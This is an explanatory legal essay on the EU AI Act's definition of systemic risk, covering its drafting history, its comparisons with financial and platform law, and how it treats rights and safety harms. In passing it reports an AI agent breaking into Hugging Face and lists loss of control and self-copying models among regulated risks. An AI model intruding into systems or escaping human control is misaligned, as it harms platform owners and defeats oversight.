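# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act: one legal definition for harms to rights and harms to safety

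## The AI Act, general-purpose models and the phrase "systemic risk"

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It binds companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Article 1 says the law aims to improve the internal market, support innovation, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024, an archive copy of the law). The Charter is the EU's bill of rights and protects privacy, personal data, free expression and equal treatment, among other things.

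The Act has its own term, "systemic risk", for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced AI models. A single definition, in Article 3(65), covers both harms to rights and harms to safety, which people usually discuss separately. Rights harms are harms to interests that the Charter protects, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or interference with free expression. Safety harms are death, injury, serious disruption or loss of human control, including through weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous AI. The definition shapes what the companies behind the most capable models must look for and guard against.

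### Rules for uses and rules for models

Most of the Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for. The Act defines an AI system as software that infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts these systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The second level, high-risk AI systems, covers uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems must identify the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The third level requires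 transparency, so users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act sets no rules for most remaining systems.

Whether a system is high-risk depends little on how sophisticated it is. A crude statistical tool trained on old hiring decisions is high-risk if an employer uses it to rank applicants. Under the Act, a provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant danger, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot make this argument if the system profiles people, as software that ranks candidates ordinarily does.

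Lawmakers at first meant to regulate only applications. The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 led them to cover the underlying models too, as the Euronews journalist Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* A model is the trained component inside a product. The same model may be used in a chatbot, a coding assistant and a recruiter's ranking tool, and rules for each use do little about a fault in the model itself.

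The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, describes such a model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free.

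The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. All providers of models in that class have further duties under Article 55. The classification depends on a model's capabilities, and the main proxy for these is the amount of computing power used in training.

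"High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate categories in the Act, not two levels on one scale. Suppose a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on one of OpenAI's most advanced models and sells it to a supermarket chain. The firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the supermarket, which uses the system, is its "deployer". OpenAI is the provider of a model with systemic risk, and would be even if nobody had ever used the model for hiring. If the firm replaced OpenAI's model with a small one of its own, the tool would still be high-risk, but there would be no systemic risk, in the Act's sense, anywhere in the chain.

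National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. Within the Commission, this work falls to the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and under the Act any reference to it means the Commission. The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, chiefly those whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model.

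### What the definition covers

The phrase "systemic risk" is older than the AI Act. In finance it usually means the danger that one failure, such as that of a large bank, will spread and bring down much of the system. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, uses the phrase for its own list of risks. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call systemic risk in AI a "critical but undertheorized challenge" and draw on finance, climate change and cybersecurity to understand it. Readers who apply the financial meaning to the AI Act will misread it, because the Act's definition does not require anything to collapse.

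What Article 3(65) does require is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so far or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to one of five interests:

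- public health
- safety
- public security
- fundamental rights
- society as a whole

Finally, the harm must be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain is the series of companies that adapt a model, build products on it and use those products.

The list does not rank fundamental rights below public security or health, and the Act's preamble also mixes the two kinds of harm. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the articles but are not binding on their own, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, along with harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy. But the opening condition applies to all of these harms, so a rights harm counts as a systemic risk only if it is specific to what the most capable models can do. Much discrimination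 by software does not require such capability.

Once a model is in the class, its provider has four main duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, from putting it on the market or from its use.
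- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

The provider must also notify the Commission that it has such a model, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as the first extra duty. None of the four duties distinguishes between harms to rights and harms to safety. Neither does the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

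Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or which harms it must cover. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. Most leading Western AI companies signed it, but Meta did not. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

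### When the rules took effect

The Act came into force in stages, and the EU changed some of the dates in July 2026. These are the most relevant parts of the amended schedule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers apply, including Article 55 |
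| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

For a year, providers of models with systemic risk had duties that nobody could enforce. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews had reported a first test case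 in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 24 November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready and the Parliament and Council judged the burden on companies heavier than expected. So the part of the Act that deals most directly with unfair hiring software will not apply until December 2027, while the rules on systemic risk already apply. Other EU law on discrimination and data protection covers employers in the meantime, but the delay gives people who worry about discrimination another reason to care how far the Act's rules for general-purpose models reach.

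### Two harms and a quarrel over priorities

A recruitment tool might rank equally qualified applicants lower when they have foreign-sounding names. Each of them would lose a chance at a job and have almost no way of finding out why. The Commission gives hiring as one example of a decision where opaque AI makes unfair treatment hard to establish. The bias shows up only as a pattern over many applications, but an auditor can already test for it by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The fault may lie with the employer, the software firm that set up the tool, or the underlying model, in which case other tools built on that model may inherit it.

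A sufficiently capable model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon by giving the advice an experienced colleague would, such as why a procedure keeps failing. There may be no victims for years, or ever, but a single attack could have a great many. Nobody can estimate the odds by counting past cases, so the evidence has to come from tests of what the model can do and from judgement about who would try. The provider is one of the few parties well placed to prevent such an attack, since the user is the person who means harm.

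The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it gives no formula for weighing a common injustice against an unlikely catastrophe. People who work on discrimination see damage happening now, often to those least able to contest it, and many resent the attention given to events that have not occurred. Those who work on weapons or loss of control worry about harm that no court could undo, and think it would be a mistake to wait for the first case. People who accept that both harms are real can still disagree sharply about where to assign the next investigator.

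Bertuzzi describes the two sides as the AI ethics tradition and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good. The second label is too narrow, because many people who worry about AI and weapons have no connection with effective altruism, and Recital 110 traces that worry to "international approaches" to AI risk.

The disagreement extends to how the AI Office should use its staff. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That same month an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control.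 "Enforcement should not be headline-driven," she said. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She said it could start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no "warning shot".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Touzet wants to narrow the list of companies and Lazaro Cabrera wants to keep the list of harms wide. A regulator could in principle do both by examining a few providers across the whole range of risks. But the regulator has a few dozen staff, so it still has to decide what to examine first, and the Commission's public statements do not make the order clear. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons-related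 incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights together in one sentence as examples of large-scale harm. The Code of Practice names the first four, but not threats to fundamental rights, as risks that every company signing its Safety and Security chapter must assess.

The AI Act uses one legal category, systemic risk, for both harms to rights and harms to safety. A provider might test its model exhaustively for help with biological weapons and hardly at all for discrimination. Whether that provider has met its duties under Article 55 depends on how far the definition covers discrimination and on who decides that.

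## Where the wording came from

Negotiators put Article 3(65) together in stages during the last weeks of 2023. By 28 November, the draft required a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models, but it did not yet list fundamental rights among the protected interests. Fundamental rights appear in the text of the December political deal. EU law had by then used the phrase "systemic risk" for years, first for banks and then for online platforms.

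### Banks

Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk to the Great Depression, when the failure of local banks set off runs across the financial system. Losses spread by contagion. When a bank cannot repay its lenders, they sell assets to raise cash. Prices fall, and other banks that hold the same assets lose money, even if they never dealt with the first bank. Hacker and colleagues quote a definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, which contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. The legal scholar Schwarcz describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

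After the 2008 financial crash, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board, a public body that monitors the whole financial system and issues warnings. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the Board, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The EU has since amended the definition so that damage to the real economy of a single member state can be enough if the functioning of the internal market also suffers.

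That definition does not mention cascades. The idea appears in the regulation's preamble, which refers to contagion and takes three criteria from guidance written for the G20. Under these criteria, supervisors judge whether an institution or market is systemically important by its size, whether others could replace its services if it failed, and how closely it is linked to the rest of the system. A fairly small institution can therefore be systemically important if many others depend on it.

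### Platforms

EU lawmakers extended the phrase to online platforms in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Article 34 of the DSA contains no definition. It has a list of four groups of risk, which Hacker and colleagues summarise along these lines:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

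Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks. They must do so at least once a year, and risks outside the list can also count (Palumbo, 2026, *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*). In finance, a public body assesses systemic risk. Under the DSA, each company assesses its own service, and outside auditors and the Commission check the result. The AI Act likewise makes providers assess their own models.

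Article 34 of the DSA lists harms to rights separately. A platform cannot leave them out because its software is ordinary, since the duty depends on the number of users and not on how advanced the technology is. A risk can also be systemic without anything breaking down. The DSA's closest equivalent to contagion is "rapid and wide" spread, as when a recommendation algorithm pushes a false health claim to millions of people.

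### The AI Act negotiations

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added an Article 4b in the position it adopted in December 2022. The article covered general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses.

Parliament went further on 14 June 2023. Its Article 28b brought the term "foundation model", a common name for large, broadly trained models, into the text for the first time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Article 28b would have required providers of all such models, whatever their risk category, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Discrimination would have been easy to place under that text, because it named fundamental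 rights and covered every foundation model without a capability test.

Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain spoke for the national governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency. A note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set out Spain's plan to sort models into tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, with abilities beyond the state of the art that "may not yet be fully understood", would also need outside testing and a system for managing risks, including systemic ones.

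The October plan also had a category for general-purpose systems used at scale. Their providers would have had to assess systemic risks because of the systems' reach, however advanced the underlying model was. The drafters clearly had the DSA in mind. One suggested cut-off was 45 million users, the same number as in the DSA. The Presidency also wanted "vetted red-testers", approved outsiders who attack models to find their flaws, and based them on the DSA's "trusted flaggers".

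But they did not yet treat harms to rights as systemic risks. The examples in the October note are risk to life, risk to public health at large, and damage to democratic processes through massive disinformation. When the Presidency described the future AI Office's work, it listed effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, then added "serious or systemic risks" as a further item.

A deal on tiers looked close after the trilogue of 24 October. Parliament had given up its demand for uniform rules on all foundation models, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reported in *AI Act at risk* (2023), and the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading companies from outside Europe. Negotiators had begun to call the upper tier "high-impact" foundation models but had not agreed on the criteria for it, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining*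 (2023).

Then France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, as the news service Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The countries' motive was partly industrial. Even after the December deal, France and Germany argued for looser rules on the most powerful AI to protect their "national champions", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

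The direct predecessor of Article 3(65) is in a second Presidency note with the same formal title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, the day after that failed meeting. Its definition of high-impact capabilities is the one now in force. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that could seriously harm "products, capital and services" and society as a whole, "including risks to national security, public policy and public health". The definition does not mention fundamental rights. The Presidency told governments that the new provisions contained "only very limited obligations", which providers could meet through codes of practice. That reads like a concession to the three large member states that were holding out.

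This draft is closer to the language of finance than the final Act is. The 2010 regulation refers to potential "serious negative consequences" for the internal market, and the November text refers to potential "serious negative impact" on products, capital and services, three of the things meant to move freely within that market. Its drafters may well have worked from the financial definition, but the Council's notes contain no statement to that effect, and finance was not the only possible source. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites a 2003 OECD report that applied "systemic risk" to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications.

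The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. The agreed text is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January. The opening condition about high-impact capabilities is word for word the same as in November, but most of what follows it is different. The new list keeps public health and society as a whole, drops national security and public policy, and adds safety, public security and fundamental rights. The removal of national security is unsurprising, since the same deal confirmed that it lies outside the Act. The requirement that harm can spread "at scale across the value chain" is also new, as are the words "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which nearly match the DSA's language on rights.

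The phrase "fundamental rights" most likely came from Parliament. Parliament had included it in June, the Presidency's November draft left it out, and the text the two sides agreed on contained it. The Council had no objection to the phrase, since "health, safety and fundamental rights" was its own formula for the risks the Act addresses. It held Parliament to that formula in most of the text, and the environment, democracy and the rule of law went into the general statement of purpose in Article 1. Article 3(65) lists none of these three, unless "society as a whole" covers them.

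The capability condition came from the Council's side. It was loosely worded in October and had reached its final form by 28 November. The Presidency presented the November draft as a merger of both institutions' positions, so Parliament's negotiators may also have contributed to it.

Reach became less important to a model's classification in the same weeks. In November a model could enter the regulated class through its capabilities or through "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the draft presumed once 10,000 business users in the EU had access. By January almost the same phrase was in the definition of systemic risk, and the number of business users was one of several criteria the Commission could weigh when designating a model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* still presents reach as an alternative to capability, which looks like a remnant of the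 earlier scheme. The change matters for harms to rights because many of them come from the wide use of unremarkable software.

Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February 2024, but the definition changed once more before the Act became law. In the January version, a risk had to have both a significant market impact because of its reach "and" negative effects on one of the five interests. In the adopted version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the market impact can come from the models' reach "or" from such effects. The January text was still subject to revision by lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws. It is unclear from the Council's notes whether the lawyer-linguists made this change or whether anyone meant it to widen the definition.

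### A financial term without the cascades

| | What must be threatened | Where the threat comes from | Is interconnection required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial regulation, 2010 | The financial system, with possible serious harm to the internal market and the real economy | Any kind of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure | Not in the definition itself, but the disruption must affect the system, and the preamble makes links between institutions a main criterion |
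| DSA, Article 34 | No definition; four groups of risk, one of them fundamental rights | Very large online platforms and search engines | No; the concern is spread among users |
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | The EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities | No; the harm must be able to spread to products built on the model |

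Palumbo thinks the DSA and the AI Act differ less than their wording suggests. "Society as a whole" is vague enough to make the AI Act's list nearly as open as the DSA's, and both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The drafters also expected overlap. The November note already included a recital under which a model built into a very large platform would be presumed to meet its AI Act duties through the DSA's risk rules, unless significant risks appeared that the DSA did not cover. These points are persuasive about which interests the two laws protect, but they do not remove the main difference for rights harms, which is that only the AI Act has a condition about the most advanced technology.

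Hacker and colleagues have a more basic complaint. They argue that a definition built on the capabilities of single models "contradicts decades of research", because research on systemic risk in finance is about how the parts of a system interact. One of their examples is a group of institutions whose models learned from similar data and so fail in the same way at the same time. If ten lenders each use a different, modest model and all ten turn down the same kind of applicant, that applicant cannot get a loan from any of them, even though no single model looks dangerous. A bank supervisor would recognise the pattern from markets where everyone holds the same assets. It is hard to fit under Article 3(65), because the danger comes from the similarity of the models and not from anything that only the most capable ones can do.

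The value-chain clause partly addresses this complaint. If thousands of products run on one model, they share its faults, and financial supervisors worry about this kind of common exposure too. But the clause covers harm that spreads from one model to the products built on it. It does not cover failures that pass from one company's system to another's, or many separate models going wrong together.

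Other scholars answer that the term serves a different purpose in the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues cite Keller and co-authors, and Kutterer, for the view that it expresses precaution under uncertainty more than any identified threat to the stability of a defined "AI system". Carey reads it in much the same way but sees this as a fault. He argues that the term stands in for ignorance of what the models will do and leaves companies to decide much of what it covers.

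The drafts support the precautionary reading. In October the Presidency justified closer attention to the most capable models by citing abilities that people did not yet fully understand. The November definition of a model with systemic risk included the reason that its outputs "may not be known and understood" when it is developed and released. The January definitions omit that clause, but nothing else in the Council's notes comes closer to explaining the label.

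Precaution is a good reason for the capability condition, but it doesn't explain the list of interests well, because the list includes familiar harms such as biased hiring. The order of drafting suggests that the combination was not fully deliberate. The condition came first, rights were added to the list in the final deal, and the Council's notes show no sign that anyone then considered how the two would work together. Lawmakers may still have wanted Article 3(65) to cover rights harms only where new capabilities create or worsen them, and to leave the rest to the rules on high-risk systems.

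## The parts of the definition

Article 3(65) is a single sentence of about 60 words. Lawmakers left it alone when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act's list of definitions only on safety components and company sizes. A harm counts as a systemic risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- There is a risk, which under Article 3(2) means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.
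- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to one of the five protected interests, which include safety and fundamental rights.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain.

The words "specific to" are the biggest obstacle to including rights harms in the definition, and they can be read in at least three ways. The market condition gets less attention, but a provider could also use it to argue that a rights harm falls outside the definition.

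Because risk is a probability of harm, a model can pose a systemic risk before it has hurt anyone. The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" have the same effect. Bias that already makes people lose out on jobs is an actual negative effect, and an attack with a biological weapon can be a foreseeable one. The Act does not explain "reasonably foreseeable" here, but it does define the foreseeable misuse of AI systems. In AGORA's copy of the law, this includes use against the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If the same idea applies to models, a provider cannot dismiss the risk of cyberattacks just because its terms of use forbid them.

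The Act does not separately define "systemic", but the EU's General Court interpreted the word for the DSA on 19 November 2025. Amazon had argued that its marketplace could not pose systemic risks because, unlike a bank, it was not part of an interconnected system. Palumbo reports in *What makes a risk "systemic"?* that the court rejected the comparison with finance and looked to "scale and impact" instead. On this reading, a risk is systemic if it could affect a significant part of the EU's population. The ruling is about platforms, and the AI Act has its own conditions, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that the word "systemic" in the AI Act implies contagion.

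### What the word "or" does

A risk can meet the market condition through the models' reach (how widely people and firms use them) or through negative effects on the five interests. Drafts such as the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (December 2023) still linked the two with "and", so a risk needed both. A company that offered a very capable model to twenty laboratories could have argued that it had too few customers to pose a systemic risk, even if the model could help someone design a pathogen.

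The final wording rules out that argument. Palumbo also concludes that a provider with few customers can generate systemic risks under the AI Act, unlike under the DSA. The change from "and" to "or" probably mattered most for safety harms, because large-scale rights harms tend to involve wide use anyway.

Because of the word "or", the definition also covers purely commercial harm. If thousands of firms ran their ordering systems on one model and a fault stopped them all for a week, the market impact would come from the model's reach, and nobody would have to show an effect on health or rights. The December draft would have required showing such an effect as well.

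The wording on reach also changed. The draft had "due to its reach", where "its" seems to refer to the risk. The law has "due to their reach", where "their" must refer to the models or their capabilities. The definition is less clear about what must have the impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues take it to be the risk. But Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists criteria for designating models, refers to the model's market impact and presumes a high impact at 10,000 business users, the same threshold as in the November 2023 draft. If Article 3(65) works the same way, a widely sold model meets the market condition through its commercial success, and the Commission would not have to show that a particular rights harm disturbs trade.

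Even then, reach alone could not make a risk systemic, because the link to high-impact capabilities is a separate condition. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, want regulators to give reach more weight. They worry that slight biases, which do little damage in one conversation, could shift what a society believes when repeated across millions. A chatbot might, for example, tend to argue against AI regulation or fall back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories. They rate these harms as less severe than those from frontier capabilities but "almost certainly materialising right now".

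Röttger and colleagues find support for their proposal in the words "due to their reach". But they also say that a model does not have to be highly capable for these harms to occur, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that begins by requiring a link to high-impact capabilities. They make a good case for regulating widely used models, but a weaker one that Article 3(65) already does so. They acknowledge that a test based on reach would burden more companies, might dilute the focus on frontier capabilities, and would require a regulator with expertise in both social bias and security.

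### What counts as the Union market

If the risk itself must have the market impact, much depends on what "Union market" means. On a narrow reading, it means trade, competition, investment and the supply of goods and services, so harm to dignity or democracy counts only if it has economic consequences. One argument for this reading is that lawmakers wrote the condition using a power to regulate the market. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. Much of the Act also follows the model of EU product safety law.

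Many harms to rights would pass even this test. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring software keeps employers from matching workers to the right jobs, and that biased credit scoring cuts some groups off from capital. The losses could be large across the EU. The narrow reading is a bigger problem for harms that are hard to price, such as false statements about private individuals or a gradual loss of trust in public debate.

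Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading. They cite a line of scholars going back to Karl Polanyi, who argued that markets depend on laws and political institutions. They describe the EU's market as a "constitutionally instituted and legally designed space". Fundamental rights are among the rules that make up this space, so a serious threat to them affects the market even if nobody loses money. They add that protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims, and that the Act's list of high-risk uses goes far beyond commerce. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because the definition still requires a market impact as well as harm to rights. They want guidelines or a new recital to confirm the broad reading, and would eventually delete the market condition.

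Both sides can cite the DSA, which also rests on Article 114 but has no market condition. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the treaty did not force lawmakers to put one in the AI Act, and they regard the Act's condition as a real limit. Palumbo concludes nearly the opposite. Because both laws serve the internal market, he thinks there may be no difference between a risk that concerns the market directly and a wider social risk that affects it indirectly. He also notes that the AI Act has a second legal basis, Article 16 of the same treaty, which covers personal data protection. That weakens the claim that the Act is only about trade.

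On the broad reading, every serious threat to rights is a market impact by definition, so the words "on the Union market" add nothing. A more modest reading would treat them mainly as a test of scale and place, so that a risk must have significant effects in the EU and not just in one company or on another continent. A harm to rights would then not need to be measurable in money, but it would need to matter to the EU as a whole. The December draft gives this reading some support because it defined the term "systemic risk at Union level", and Article 55 still uses the words "at Union level" for the risks that providers must assess.

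### Disinformation before an election

Suppose someone uses a leading model to run thousands of fake accounts before a national election. Each account chats with voters in a local style and persuades them that their polling station has moved. On the narrow reading, the provider could argue that no market suffered, because what the victims lost was their vote. The Commission would have to show that the accounts had a significant economic effect, such as a fall in investment after a disputed result.

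The market condition is easy to meet on the broad reading, because Article 1 of the Act counts democracy among the fundamental rights it protects, and those rights are part of the legal order on which the market depends. On the modest reading, the condition is also met if the campaign is large enough. If a model can meet the condition through its own commercial reach, a popular model meets it even on the narrow reading.

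The provider might also argue that a national election is a matter for one country. Amazon made a similar argument against the DSA, and the General Court replied that the EU has a democratic process of its own. Palumbo infers that a risk can arise at EU level even if only users in a single member state are exposed to it.

For elections, the narrow reading, which counts only economic damage, seems unlikely to prevail, because Recital 110 mentions negative effects on democratic processes and the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. The other condition, a link to high-impact capabilities, is harder to meet, since an old, cheap model can also write a false notice about a polling station. The Commission would have to identify something that the most capable models add, perhaps the ability to sustain thousands of convincing conversations at once. If the same campaign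 ran on a very large social network, the network's duties under the DSA would apply whether or not either condition was met.

### Spread along the value chain

The Act does not define "value chain". Hacker and colleagues describe the spread of harm as vertical, from a model into the products that companies build with it, whereas the DSA deals with horizontal spread from user to user. In their example, a leading language model's biased outputs turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation. An unconnected bank and employer could then make the same mistake about the same person. The definition requires only that the harm "can be propagated", so it does not have to have spread already.

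The grammar also leaves unclear what the words about propagation apply to. They come straight after the five interests, so they might apply only to negative effects on those interests and not to market impact through reach. Hacker and colleagues read them as a condition for every systemic risk, and the Code of Practice treats propagation at scale as an essential feature. The difference probably matters little, since a model with wide reach will usually have many products built on it.

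The value-chain condition suits bias better than weapons. Products built on a biased model can inherit its bias, which is the kind of spread the condition describes. But a person who gets help with a pathogen from the provider's own chatbot has hardly used a value chain, and the damage then spreads by infection. The best answer is that the dangerous capability itself spreads. Unless someone blocks it, it is available in every product built on the model, and an attacker can choose the product with the weakest safeguards. Lawmakers surely meant to include this case, given how prominent weapons are in Recital 110. Rights harms therefore meet the value-chain condition more easily than safety harms do, while the reverse is true for the condition on high-impact capabilities.

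### Recital 110 and its legal weight

The Act's own examples of systemic risk are in Recital 110. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu begins with broad groups of harm and says that they are not a complete list:

- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety
- negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security
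- the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content

The recital then says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's life. It names factors that influence these risks, including misuse, reliability, fairness, autonomy, access to tools and how a provider releases the model. The recital therefore treats fairness as an influence on systemic risk before it turns to particular dangers.

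The recital takes those dangers from "international approaches" to AI risk. The list starts with deliberate misuse and with models that escape human control because their behaviour does not match what people intend. It continues with weapons (which a model might make easier to design or acquire), hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence includes harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy, without indicating that they matter less. The last item is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is the closest the recital comes to the cascades that worry financial regulators.

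Nearly all of this was already in the December 2023 draft. The main difference is that the draft also mentioned "otherwise harmful content", a phrase that could have covered almost anything. The final text mentions only illegal, false or discriminatory content.

A recital explains a law but does not create duties. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The court added in later cases that a recital cannot support a reading that clearly contradicts a provision's wording. But when the wording allows more than one reading, judges often use the recitals to choose between them.

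Recital 110 contradicts the claim that bias can never be a systemic risk, but it does not make all large-scale bias a systemic risk, because it cannot remove the link to high-impact capabilities in Article 3(65). Nor can Recital 111, which presents reach as an alternative to capability and is one of the passages that Röttger and colleagues rely on. The recitals are more useful in the dispute about the phrase "Union market", because it is open to several meanings and many of the harms in Recital 110 are not mainly economic.

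### Who decides what the open terms mean

Palumbo objects mainly that the systemic-risk rules leave political decisions to companies and the Commission. Charter rights have an established legal meaning, but terms such as "public security" and "society as a whole" are vague and politically contested. He thinks systemic risk could include long-term effects such as unemployment and inequality. A provider has to decide whether to include such effects in its risk assessment and how much harm is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in both decisions. The Commission then makes political choices too when it accepts the provider's judgement or pushes for a different one.

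Palumbo calls the providers' powers "quasi-regulatory" and asks whether they are compatible with the *Meroni* doctrine, which comes from a 1950s judgment of the Court of Justice and limits the powers that EU lawmakers can delegate to other bodies. He says the question needs more research and does not claim that the rules are unlawful.

Hacker and colleagues report two related criticisms that other scholars developed mainly in work on the DSA. Rachel Griffin argues that turning broad, value-laden terms into concrete measures involves power struggles among regulators, companies, civil society and experts. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which researchers from different disciplines can model the same systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and nobody has a principled method for choosing between them. If a chatbot is politically slanted, an engineer might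 count slanted answers, a political scientist might measure changes in voters' opinions, and a lawyer might look for a breach of the Charter. They could easily disagree about whether there was a serious risk.

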